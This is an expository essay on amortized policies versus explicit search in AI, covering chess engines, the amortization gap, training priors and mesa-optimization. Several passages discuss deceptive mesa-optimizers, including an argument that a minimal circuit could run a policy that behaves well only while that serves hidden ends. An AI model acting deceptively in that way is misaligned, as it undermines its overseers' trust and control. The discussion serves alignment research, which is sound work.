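# Amortized Policies, Explicit Search and the Runtime Cost of Planning

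## Two ways to choose an action: search now or use what was learned

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out, at the moment of choice, what different actions would lead to. A system can instead give a response that it learned in training. Planning requires computation at every decision. A learned response relies mostly on computation already done in training, so computer scientists call it *amortized*, an accounting term for spreading an expense over later use.

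Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give a chess position that a program can handle either by searching or by using what it has learned. White's only winning move is knight to g6, where a pawn can take the knight. Black's only reply is to take it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A program that searches lists White's legal moves, Black's replies to each, and White's moves after those, and finds a branch that ends in mate at the third step. A search that stopped after the second step and counted pieces would reject the winning move, because White has just lost a knight at that point.

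Leela Chess Zero, the neural-network engine that Jenner and colleagues studied, also normally searches, but they switched the search off and used only the network. The network processes the position in a single pass through 15 layers and outputs a probability for each legal move, with knight to g6 the highest. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

One pass through a network uses a small, fixed amount of computation, while a search can use as much as it is given. That limit may shape what training produces. Much writing on AI risk concerns systems that are *outcome-directed*, meaning that they select actions because of the results they predict for them. If a network must answer in one pass, training may favor learned responses over this kind of selection, so even a very capable network might not be outcome-directed. But the network might also learn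 to search within the pass, or the limit might stop mattering once a model can write down its reasoning.

### Terms

A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Leela's network is a policy when used without search. A *value function* estimates how well things will go from a given situation or after a given action; in chess, that is roughly the chance of winning. A *world model* predicts what follows from an action. The rules of chess are a perfect world model, which makes search unusually easy in chess.

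Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has the same distinction. *Model-free* control picks actions from learned values or habits, while *model-based* control uses a world model before acting.

A *forward pass* is one run of a neural network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers. Each layer uses the output of the one before it, so the number of layers limits the computation's *serial depth*, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. A language model runs one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. *Chain of thought* is text that a language model writes before its answer. The model can read this text as it continues, so later passes can build on the output of earlier ones.

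*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows a tree of possible moves a little at a time, using estimates of which branches are promising to decide where to grow it next. Leela's full engine and DeepMind's AlphaZero both use it. A *ply* is a single move by one player, so a search four plies deep covers two moves by each side. The usual measure of playing strength is the *Elo* rating, where a lead of 400 points predicts a score of about 91%.

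### Direct and amortized optimization

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes both extremes. One machine follows every line of play to the end of the game. There are about 10^120 variations from the opening position, so at one variation per microsecond the first move would take more than 10^90 years. The other machine looks up the correct move in a "dictionary" of every possible position, which would need roughly 10^43 entries. A trained policy is a workable version of the dictionary. Leela's network has 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far too few to store positions one by one, so it has to use what positions have in common.

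Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the general form of this contrast into debates about AI risk in 2022, with *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. He took the terms from statistics, and argued that the two kinds of system would differ in their safety as well as their cost. *Direct* optimization computes a fresh answer for the situation at hand. Write $x$ for the situation, $a$ for an action, $o$ for the outcome and $U(o)$ for how good that outcome is. Then a direct optimizer returns

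$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(o) \mid x, a\,],$$

the action with the highest expected utility given $x$. *Amortized* optimization fits the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ so that its answers are good on average over a distribution $p(x)$ of situations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(o) \mid x, \pi_\theta(x)\,]\,\big].$$

The maximization in the upper formula runs over actions, and it runs again for every new $x$. In the lower one it runs over parameters, during training. When a situation arrives there is nothing left to maximize, and the system just evaluates $\pi_{\theta^*}(x)$. (Millidge's own formulas concern the fitting of statistical distributions. Readers who commented on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* pointed out that for choosing actions an optimum over actions is the natural way to put it.)

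*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) compares two ways to learn $\theta^*$. The regression-based method solves many cases the slow way, then adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the solutions. In control problems, this is behavioral cloning, the imitation of an expert. The objective-based method needs no solved cases, because it scores the network's own outputs with the objective and adjusts the parameters to raise the score. Millidge describes amortization mainly as learning from a dataset of solutions, but much of reinforcement learning uses the objective-based method because the correct actions, such as the torques for a robot's joints, are not available to learn from.

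With language models, both approaches can serve the same objective. Suppose a developer has a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. The developer can use rejection sampling, in which the language model writes many answers to a question and only the one with the best score is kept. Or the developer can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model against those scores until a single answer tends to score well. A commenter on Millidge's post described this as something like the difference between direct and amortized optimization, but added that the match with Millidge's description is not exact, because RLHF learns by reinforcement and not from a set of solved cases.

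The distribution $p(x)$ appears only in the amortized formula. This matters because a network too small to handle every situation equally well will do best on average by handling the common ones well and neglecting rare ones. A direct optimizer works only on the present situation, however common or rare it is. Millidge compares the two at the limit of infinite computation, where the direct optimizer finds the best solution and the amortized one finds the best guess that its training data support. A reader fairly objected that unlimited computation could also generate unlimited data, but the data would still have to include the situations that later matter.

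### The amortization gap

Using the fitted function in place of a fresh optimization usually loses something. For a situation $x$, the loss is

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(o) \mid x, a^*(x)\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(o) \mid x, \pi_{\theta^*}(x)\,] \ \ge\ 0.$$

This is the *amortization gap*, a term from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018). A variational autoencoder has two networks. One generates images from a short hidden code, and the other, the encoder, estimates which codes could have produced a given image. The encoder is the amortized part. Its estimate can be poor because the family of distributions it may choose from contains no good match, or because it picks a worse member of the family than it could have. Cremer and colleagues distinguished these causes by optimizing the estimate afresh for each image. The resulting improvement was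 the amortization gap.

On handwritten digits, the gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability) out of a total error of 2.77. On pictures of clothing it was 4.22 of 7.28, and on a simplified set of color photographs it was 37.47 of 52.22. The gap's share of the error therefore grew from just under half to more than 70% as the images got harder. The gap arose because one network produced the results for every image, and those results were not perfect for each one. Unfamiliar data was not the cause, since all the measurements used images from the training set. A larger encoder narrowed the gap on clothing to 3.09.

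Policies have the same problem. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) found states in simulated robot tasks where a policy network's output was far from the best available setting. This reduced performance only slightly, but it did more harm to exploration, because the robot rarely tried the most valuable actions and so collected worse data. Marino and colleagues also point to a limitation that greater accuracy would not fix. When the objective changes, a policy network keeps giving the old answer until someone retrains it, whereas a direct optimizer changes its answer at once because it uses the objective while choosing.

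The inequality above holds only when the policy is compared with an exact optimum, which real searches rarely reach. A shallow chess search that scores positions crudely can easily play worse than a good policy, even though the policy uses less computation.

### What each way costs

Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. A full search four plies deep must therefore evaluate 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions, whereas a policy evaluates only the current one. At six plies, the search reaches 729 million positions, which Shannon rounded up to a billion. He noted that evaluating a billion positions at one microsecond each would take more than 16 minutes per move.

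These figures are for exhaustive search. A standard technique, alpha-beta pruning, drops a line of play as soon as it is certain that one of the players would avoid it. If the program looks at the best moves first, pruning gives the same answer and cuts the 810,000 to about 1,800, which is still far more than one.

Against this stands the cost of training. Let training cost $C$ evaluations, a search $s$ per decision and the policy $p$ per decision. The policy has paid for itself after

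$$N^* = \frac{C}{s - p}$$

decisions. With a billion evaluations for training, 10,000 for each search and one for each use of the policy, $N^*$ is about 100,000. At 40 moves a game that is 2,500 games, a trivial number for a program that plays online all day and more than most people play in a lifetime of casual chess. If the alternative were the full four-ply search, the policy would break even after some 1,235 decisions, or 31 games.

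The break-even calculation should also include the amortization gap. Suppose the policy's weaker choices do as much harm, on average, as using $g$ extra evaluations per decision. The denominator then becomes $s - p - g$. If $g$ is 5,000, the break-even point doubles to about 200,000 decisions, and if $g$ reaches $s - p$, the policy never breaks even.

Statisticians face the same choice and have measured break-even points for it. Their slow method is usually Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which fits a model to one data set by long random sampling and must start again for the next. The alternative, *amortized inference*, trains a network to go straight from data to answer.

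- For pairs of stars that eclipse each other, *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) reports about 45 hours on 80 processor cores for a typical MCMC fit, against 0.45 milliseconds for the trained network. Training took about as many runs of the physical model as a single MCMC fit, so by that count the network is ahead by about the second pair of stars.
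- *ASPIRE* (2024) counts solutions of the wave equation in ultrasound imaging: 9,000 for training and 8 per image afterwards. Optimizing each image separately costs 600, and the network breaks even after about 15 images. Against a better separate method, at 3,802 per image, it does so by the third.
- In *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which deals with data in the form of networks, training took 38.85 minutes and MCMC took 33 minutes for 500 test cases. At that rate amortization starts to win near the 590th case.

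*Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) gives a similar range, from five data sets or fewer to dozens. The numbers are low partly because the researchers could simulate as many training cases as they liked, from the same distribution as the tests. An agent in an open-ended world has no such supply, and its $C$ may be enormous. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) cites large language models as the clearest example of amortization. BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, needed over a million hours of processor time to train, which makes sense only if the model is used a very large number of times. Millidge wrote in reply to a comment that he knew of no good model for how best to split a fixed budget between training and search.

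### Between the two

Almost every strong system combines search with what it has learned. Shannon's practical design for a chess program already contains places where learning can be added to search. A function $f(P)$ scores a position $P$, so that the search can stop long before the end of the game. A second function, $g(P)$, tests whether the position is quiet enough for the score to be meaningful, because counting pieces halfway through an exchange of queens is misleading. A third, $h(P, M)$, judges whether a move $M$ is worth exploring. Shannon expected people to write these functions by hand. In present terms, $f$ is a value function and $h$ acts as a policy, and networks can learn both.

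Both greatly reduce the amount of search. A value function lets the program stop searching at any depth, even after a single ply. This minimal search is called a *one-ply lookup*: the program scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best score. A policy proposes a few candidate moves at each position, so the program doesn't have to search all 30.

| Way of choosing, with 30 legal moves | Evaluations per decision |
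|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1 |
| One-ply lookup | 30 |
| Four plies, policy proposes three moves each time | 121 (40 by the policy, 81 by the value function) |
| Four plies, all moves | 810,000 |
| Six plies, all moves | 729,000,000 |

Human experts are near the middle of this table. Shannon cites an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud about a position, considered 44 positions before choosing a move. AlphaZero combines a learned policy and value function with MCTS, and trains the policy on the results of the search.

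Amos defines the same middle ground by whether a model can use the objective when it produces an answer. A *fully amortized* model cannot, while a *semi-amortized* model can, and typically improves a first guess over a few steps. Marino and colleagues propose a semi-amortized remedy for the amortization gap. Their network receives its current guess and the direction in which a change would raise the estimated value, and revises the guess several times before the robot moves. It came closer to the best action than a one-shot policy did, and could adapt to a value estimate it had not trained with. In statistics, *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) places the amortized network and MCMC at opposite ends of a trade-off between speed and reliability, and uses diagnostic checks to combine them.

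### What counts as search

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether a given program searches. In the LessWrong forum thread *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, Ivan Vendrov defended a post in which he had defined search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best one. Under his definition, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, and a thermostat is at the least search-like end. A network that improved an initial guess in five steps would hardly be searching by this measure, because nearly all the optimization would have gone into producing the guess.

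Another contributor thought this far too narrow. He argued that trying actions one after another is only brute force, and that good problem solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. He proposed to call a process search if it takes in a problem from some broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Vendrov answered with Gauss-Jordan elimination, the schoolbook method for systems of linear equations. Given $x + y = 5$ and $x - y = 1$, it adds the equations to get $2x = 6$, which gives $x = 3$ and then $y = 2$. The method solves any problem in its class, so it fits the proposed definition, but it never tries a value and rejects it, and Vendrov found it quite strange to call it search. The other contributor did not dispute the example, and replied that he does treat "search" as nearly synonymous with "optimization" in a narrow sense. To a further objection,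 that his definition seems to include even lookup tables, he answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, but this depends heavily on what counts as "small".

The disagreement extended to real systems such as AlphaZero. One participant was sure that its policy network performs search even when run on its own. Vendrov expected that it does not, but admitted he was confused about a network trained to imitate a search. They concluded that they were probably using different definitions.

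The narrow sense of search is the useful one for a question about computation, because it involves predicting and scoring every candidate, which takes computation that the wide sense doesn't require. *Explicit search* here means generating candidate actions or plans at decision time, predicting their results and choosing by those results. MCTS fits this definition, and a one-ply lookup barely does. A policy that outputs an action directly does not, even if it learned all its moves from a search. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* has a well-known, stricter definition which, as quoted in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, also requires the system to contain an explicit representation of the objective.

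Explicit search is only one way to choose an action for its predicted consequences. Amos notes that engineers have an efficient solution, called the linear quadratic regulator, for machines whose motion follows linear equations and whose costs are quadratic. It derives the best action algebraically from a model of the machine and a cost function, without generating and rejecting candidate actions.

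It also doesn't matter where the search takes place. A program wrapped around a network can carry it out, and in principle so can the network's own layers. Jenner and colleagues report finding *look-ahead* inside Leela, which is the internal use of information about later moves, such as the rook's move to h4. A network could use that information without ever comparing one line of play with another.

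## What training selects for: short programs or fast ones

Training adjusted Leela's parameters until the network's moves were good, but nobody chose how it would find them. Many different computations could have produced equally good moves, so whether a network learns to search internally depends partly on which computations training tends to reach. A search routine is a short program that runs slowly, while a large stock of learned responses is a long program that runs fast. Training should therefore tend to produce search if it favors short programs and learned responses if it favors fast ones.

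Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made both arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper is about the *mesa-optimizer*, a trained network that runs its own optimization process, such as a search over plans. They call the training process that produces the network the *base optimizer*. This is usually gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the network's error.

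### Search as a compressed policy

Suppose a network has to output a path through one long and complicated maze. It could store the solution as a list of turns, but the list gets longer as the maze does. A program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short, and its length doesn't depend on the maze. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training selects hard enough for short programs, it might produce a general maze-solver even though it only used one maze.

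"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a mesa-optimizer as a compressed version of the policy it ends up following, because training only has to encode how to search for good actions, not the actions themselves. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work), does well in all of them. The paper suggests that a network that played chess well without an external search program would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally. Compression only helps where there is structure to exploit, so a network that learns to classify random noise is unlikely to benefit from it.

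John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who argued with Ivan Vendrov about what "search" means, thought one could probably rule out a policy made of many separate responses, each triggered by its own kind of situation. His reason was that explicit search with a simple objective would be much more compact. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, quotes this as a forceful version of the compression argument and then disputes it.

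### A model of the choice

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on program length. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The base optimizer can do this optimization during training, by selecting good responses, or the trained network can do it at run time, by selecting good actions.

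Suppose that an environment contains $N$ different situations, and that each requires a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimization, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It costs $f(x)$ of those bits to build a learner that can do $x$ bits of optimization whenever it runs. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning responses, and have to be divided among all $N$ situations. The learner's own $x$ bits don't have to be divided, because at run time it only deals with the situation it is in. Each situation therefore receives a total of

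$$B(x) = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and the model assumes that training finds the $x$ that makes this total largest, with $f(x)$ no greater than $P$.

Take $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x$. Then

$$B(x) = \frac{1000 - 10x}{N} + x = \frac{1000}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{10}{N}\right)x.$$

Each additional bit of search uses ten bits of training, which could instead have provided $10/N$ bits of tuning in each of the $N$ situations. With fewer than ten situations, the lost tuning is greater than the search gained, so the best choice is no search at all. With exactly ten, every value of $x$ gives a total of 100 bits. With more than ten, each added bit of search raises the total, so the best choice is to use the whole training budget to build the searcher, which gives $x = 100$.

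That last result assumes the learner can run as much search as training can build. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that $x$ must have a maximum because the learner's computing power is limited. The table shows what happens if the maximum is 20.

| Situations ($N$) | No search ($x = 0$) | Search at the cap ($x = 20$) | Search without a cap ($x = 100$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 180 | 100 |
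| 20 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 | 100 |

The cap doesn't move the threshold, which is still ten situations, but it greatly reduces the gain from search. With 20 situations, the gain over no search falls from 50 bits to 10, and with 100 it falls from 90 to 18. The cap also changes how the best learner divides its bits between tuned responses and search. At $N = 20$, the capped learner gets 40 of its 60 bits from tuned responses and only 20 from search.

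Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that the situations have nothing in common. If 5% of all tuning helped in every situation and only the other 95% had to be divided among them, the threshold would rise from 10 situations to 19. If 10% helped everywhere, search would never be the better use of training, however large $N$ got, because the ten bits of training needed for one bit of search would have provided more than one bit in every situation if spent on tuning. Chess positions have a lot in common, so the number of positions is a bad estimate of $N$. Hubinger and colleagues concede that $N$ is somewhat vague, since an environment can be divided into situations at several levels.

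The model also makes $f$ independent of $N$, on the grounds that an optimization algorithm looks much the same in any environment. That is reasonable for the search procedure, but a searcher also has to predict what its actions will do, and the knowledge this takes may well grow with the variety of situations. If $f$ for a given amount of search rose in proportion to $N$, more variety would not favor search.

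Finally, the straight line $f(x) = 10x$ means that a tenth of a search algorithm gives a tenth of the benefit, but real algorithms may do nothing useful until most of their parts are in place. If any search at all requires a fixed overhead of 200 bits, the threshold doubles to 20 situations with the cap at 20. Without the cap it would be only 12.5, because the learner could spread the overhead over more search. Gradient descent faces a further difficulty, which Hubinger and colleagues call *reachability*. It improves a network little by little, so it may never reach a good algorithm if the half-built versions perform badly.

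### Charging for time

The model does not account for the time search takes to run. Hubinger and colleagues consider running time separately. They hypothesize that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time disfavors them. They expect a time penalty would lead the base optimizer to do more of the work in advance, by building in heuristics, and leave less for the network to do when it runs.

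Theoretical computer science has measures that combine the two. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some output is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, no matter how long the program runs. Leonid Levin's *Kt complexity* adds the logarithm of the running time. If $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ and $t(p, y)$ is the number of steps it takes to produce $y$, then

$$Kt(y) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p, y)\,\}.$$

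Doubling the running time costs the same as making the program one bit longer.

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) turned a similar idea into a probability distribution that a predictor can use as its starting assumption about what data to expect. He defined it using a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program of length $|p|$ gets $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so each extra bit of length halves its time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) showed that this gives a program a weight of $2^{-2|p|}/t$, up to a constant factor. It also proposed a variant with weight $2^{-|p|}/t$, which corresponds exactly to Kt. Both give little probability to data that is slow to compute. The total probability of all data that takes more than $t$ steps is at most inversely proportional to $t$.

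To see how these measures treat search, suppose a maze has a solution of 1,000 left-or-right turns. A lookup table stores the turns in 1,000 bits and prints them in 1,024 steps. A search program is 500 bits long and explores the maze in $2^{20}$ steps, about a million. The numbers are invented, but any large maze would give a similar pattern. Lower scores are better.

| Measure | Lookup table | Search program |
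|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 1,000 | 500 |
| Kt: length + log of time | 1,010 | 520 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior: twice the length + log of time | 2,010 | 1,020 |
| Time alone | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Despite its name, the speed prior favors the search program even more than Kt does, because it counts length twice. Under Kt, the search would have to run for more than $2^{510}$ steps before the table scored better. Kt counts only the logarithm of running time, so a brute-force search through $2^b$ candidate answers adds about $b$ bits to the score, the same as storing one $b$-bit answer. For a single problem, storing and searching therefore score about equally, apart from the length of the search program. For $N$ unrelated problems, the table needs $Nb$ bits, while the search program stays the same length.

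A penalty proportional to running time, rather than to its logarithm, can reverse the result. If the measure added one bit for every 2,000 steps, the search program would score about 1,024 and the table just over 1,000. Which program scores better can therefore depend on how steeply the penalty grows with running time, not just on whether there is one.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger (2022) uses "speed prior" for a whole class of measures, including steep ones, and argues that a strong enough time penalty produces a table that memorizes everything. His example is a box of bouncing spheres. If most spheres collide only with close neighbors during training, a program selected for speed will check only for those collisions and will fail once the spheres mix. A program selected for brevity will check every pair, because that rule is simpler to state. A mild time penalty does much less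 harm. Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor based on their variant of the speed prior makes only on the order of $\log n$ errors on a sequence of $n$ symbols, if some program can generate the sequence deterministically in polynomial time.

### Can the smallest circuit contain a search?

Circuit size is a measure for which running time and program length are almost the same thing. A *boolean circuit* is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates. Without loops, a circuit that repeats a step a million times needs a million copies of the gates for that step. Circuit size therefore counts every step of a search, but it also counts the gates that store answers.

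Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so happens to serve them. He suspected it could not. If a circuit reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should, one could replace the reasoning with its conclusion. The new circuit would be smaller and would never decide otherwise. He had no proof, and noted that no efficient method can shrink every such circuit, because the reasoning could be cryptographically scrambled.

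Hubinger and colleagues conjectured a bolder version, which they labeled speculative, in which neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. That would rule out internal search of any kind in such circuits, with or without hidden goals.

A few months later the lead author, Evan Hubinger, published *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019), whose argument seems to count against both versions. He starts from tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". For a large enough collection of such tasks, he suggests, the smallest circuit would train a model on the supplied data and then run it, which is a search over policies. Now suppose that for at least one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, meaning one that behaves well only while that serves some other end. Hubinger then combines all the tasks into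 one big task, in which the circuit first receives one of the originals at random. The smallest circuit for the big task is the same circuit as before, so when it receives the task in question, it finds and runs a deceptive policy. Selecting for a small circuit doesn't prevent this, because it makes the search for a policy fast without making the search favor fast policies.

A commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is or on whether the circuit searches. It shows that a question about many tasks is equivalent to a question about one. The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks would train a model at all, which another commenter doubted. That commenter argued that people use machine learning because they can't directly write a program that recognizes images, but if such a program exists, it would be faster, and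 selecting for speed would find it. Hubinger replied that a learning algorithm, unlike a table of answers, doesn't grow with every task. For example, he thought that if the tasks were to find the minimums of enough different convex (bowl-shaped) functions, it would be hard to do better than gradient descent.

The maze example illustrates his reply. If each of the search program's million steps takes ten gates, the search circuit has about ten million gates. A table needs at least 1,000 gates for every maze it covers, so the search circuit is smaller once there are more than around 10,000 mazes. But this comparison omits the possibility the commenter came to favor, a collection of good heuristics that solves the problems directly and is smaller than both the table and the search circuit. Nobody has shown that such a collection always exists, and the conjecture is false if even one problem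 has no such collection.

### A cap is not a charge

All these measures make a program pay for the time it uses. Ordinary training doesn't. Write $L(\theta)$ for the error of a network with parameters $\theta$ and $t(\theta)$ for its running time. Training with a charge for time would solve

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda\, t(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a step. Training an ordinary feedforward network, one that runs through its layers once, is closer to

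$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad t(\theta) \le t_{\max}.$$

Leela's network runs through all its layers whether the position is a mate in one or a difficult endgame. Reaching an answer in an early layer brings no benefit, and the network can't add layers for a harder position. Developers sometimes penalize language models for the length of their written reasoning, but that is separate from the number of layers in a pass. Hubinger and colleagues describe the need to finish by the time of the output as an "implicit penalty on time complexity". This penalty applies only to computations that don't fit in the available layers, so a search that fits, and uses layers that would otherwise do nothing, isn't penalized.

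The size of a network is easy to confuse with its running time. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger cites *double descent*, the finding that as a network grows, its performance on new data can worsen until about the size where it first fits its training data perfectly, then improve again. If smaller networks are faster, the fastest network that fits the data is near the size where performance on new data is worst. A commenter objected that these experiments vary the width of the layers, and that networks with the same number of layers run at about the same speed. Hubinger notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. This is weak evidence that those networks did not rely much on long chains of computation, such as a deep search would need.

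The cap does matter when different computations need the same resources, and Vendrov bases his case on this. He suggests that a human programmer looks for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly, and usually ends up with some form of search. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answer within a budget of something like 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Search uses computation and memory that could have gone into a better policy, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favors short programs strongly enough to make up for this. He expects training to produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something people have no good intuitions for.

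His objection fits into the 2019 model with one more term. Suppose that each bit of search at run time displaces heuristics worth $r$ bits. The total becomes

$$B(x) = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + (1 - r)\,x,$$

and with $f(x) = 10x$ search pays only when $N$ exceeds $10/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.5, the threshold is 20 situations. If $r$ is 0.9, it is 100, and if $r$ is 1 or more, no amount of variety helps. What had been a question about the number of situations becomes mostly a question about $r$, which nobody has measured.

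Vendrov allows that $r$ can be low. Randomly generated mazes have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so search displaces little of value, and he thinks a preference for simplicity could then be decisive. He also limits his claim to search. A network might still represent an outcome and act to bring it about without searching, as a thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one.

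Humans are the usual counterexample, since evolution produced them and they plan. Vendrov answers that evolution selects strongly for short descriptions because it works through the genome, which is tiny compared with the brain it specifies, whereas gradient descent sets each parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same point in 2019, calling the genome an "information funnel" that current deep learning lacks.

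### How cheap can search get?

A search that enumerates whole plans and scores them would be a poor use of 50 serial steps. Wentworth had already dismissed that kind of search as brute force, and he illustrated the alternative with a trip to the grocery store. Someone planning the trip notices that time is the tightest constraint, finds a free hour in the calendar, chooses the store closest to where they will be, and fills in the rest later. Each decision rules out a huge number of possible plans without examining any of them.

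This relies on heuristics, which Wentworth argues can be produced by general methods. Without such methods, general search could not be efficient, because heuristics seem specific to particular problems. One method is to relax the problem by ignoring most of its constraints, then use the easy solution as a guide to the hard one. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. A program can use the length of that line to choose which corridors to try first, which is how the standard algorithm A* finds routes. Straight-line distance is useless for many other problems, but on a road map it works for nearly any start and destination. Wentworth thinks heuristics typically depend much more on the environment than on the goal. A network could then learn one set of heuristics and use it for many goals, which would make search faster to run and easier to build.

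He also argues from recursion. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A procedure that accepts any destination can call itself to solve each part of the route. If training favors compact programs, it should favor one such general procedure over many specialized ones.

In terms of the extended model, Wentworth is arguing that $r$ is small, and the argument about heuristics supports that. But it also narrows the disagreement. Vendrov remarks that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action, which would make it the same as optimal control. As a search becomes more efficient, it relies more on heuristics and compares fewer candidates. It would still differ from a bundle of learned responses because it accepts a goal as an input and produces a different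 plan when the goal changes.

The argument from recursion is weaker for a feedforward network. A program can call the same procedure for every search step, but each layer of the network normally has its own parameters, so using the result of one step in the next requires another copy of the procedure in a later layer. The saving in length from recursion therefore mostly disappears when the steps must run in sequence. Steps that run in parallel can share parameters, because a transformer, the usual design for language models, applies the same parameters at every position in its input.

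### What small weights select for

Vendrov also argued that gradient descent favors a small norm, which roughly means parameters close to zero, rather than short programs. Developers often encourage this with *weight decay*, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Some readers of his post thought training would still favor short programs, because simple behaviors take up more of the space of possible parameter settings, and a process that starts at a random point is more likely to land on them. Vendrov's counterexample was a model that is just a square table of numbers that multiplies its input. Almost every random setting of that model has no description shorter than the table itself.

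Two later results show what a small norm implies, which depends on whether the network can reuse its layers. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studied feedforward residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. He proved that minimizing a certain weighted norm of the parameters approximately minimizes the size of the circuit that computes the same function, but the guarantee allows a size up to the square of the smallest possible. If 10,000 gates would suffice, it allows 100 million, which is more than enough for the maze search. His norm also differs from the one in ordinary weight decay, and he has not proved that gradient descent reaches its minimum. Still, the result suggests a preference for small circuits over short programs. Jacot says small circuits do worse than short programs on tasks where the running time is much larger than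 the description length, as it is when a short program runs a long search.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, reached a different result for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and have as much working memory as they need. The weights have fixed precision, so that each is a multiple of some smallest value $\delta$. For a function $f$ with Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the smallest norm that can compute it satisfies

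$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power $p$, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need roughly 50,000 weights of the smallest size. Running time doesn't appear in the formula, so a network that loops a billion times scores no worse than one that loops ten times. In such a network the compression argument of 2019 recovers most of its force, and the maze-solver beats the table.

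The theorem concerns the best possible network, and Musat does not discuss whether training would find it. Musat's results also give little support to the argument from the space of parameter settings. As looped networks with random, independent weights grew larger, almost all of them either had large norms or never produced any output. Earlier work on networks without loops had found a closer match between random weights and simple functions.

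A language model is feedforward within a single forward pass, but a chain of thought reuses the same layers for every token, which Musat counts as a form of looping. Training would then favor small circuits for what the model computes in a single pass, and short programs, even slow ones, for what it computes over many passes.

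## How much planning fits in one forward pass

Whatever training favors, a search inside a network has to fit into the network's layers. The number of layers limits only how much the network can do in sequence. Each layer does a huge number of multiplications and additions in parallel, and a wider layer does more.

How much planning fits in one forward pass depends on whether planning can be split into parallel work, as addition can. A single worker adding 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions, one after another. A team of 512 can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after ten rounds.

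### Circuits of fixed depth

The *depth* of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive, depth is also the time the circuit takes. Depth measures only serial computation, since parallel work adds to the circuit's size but not its depth.

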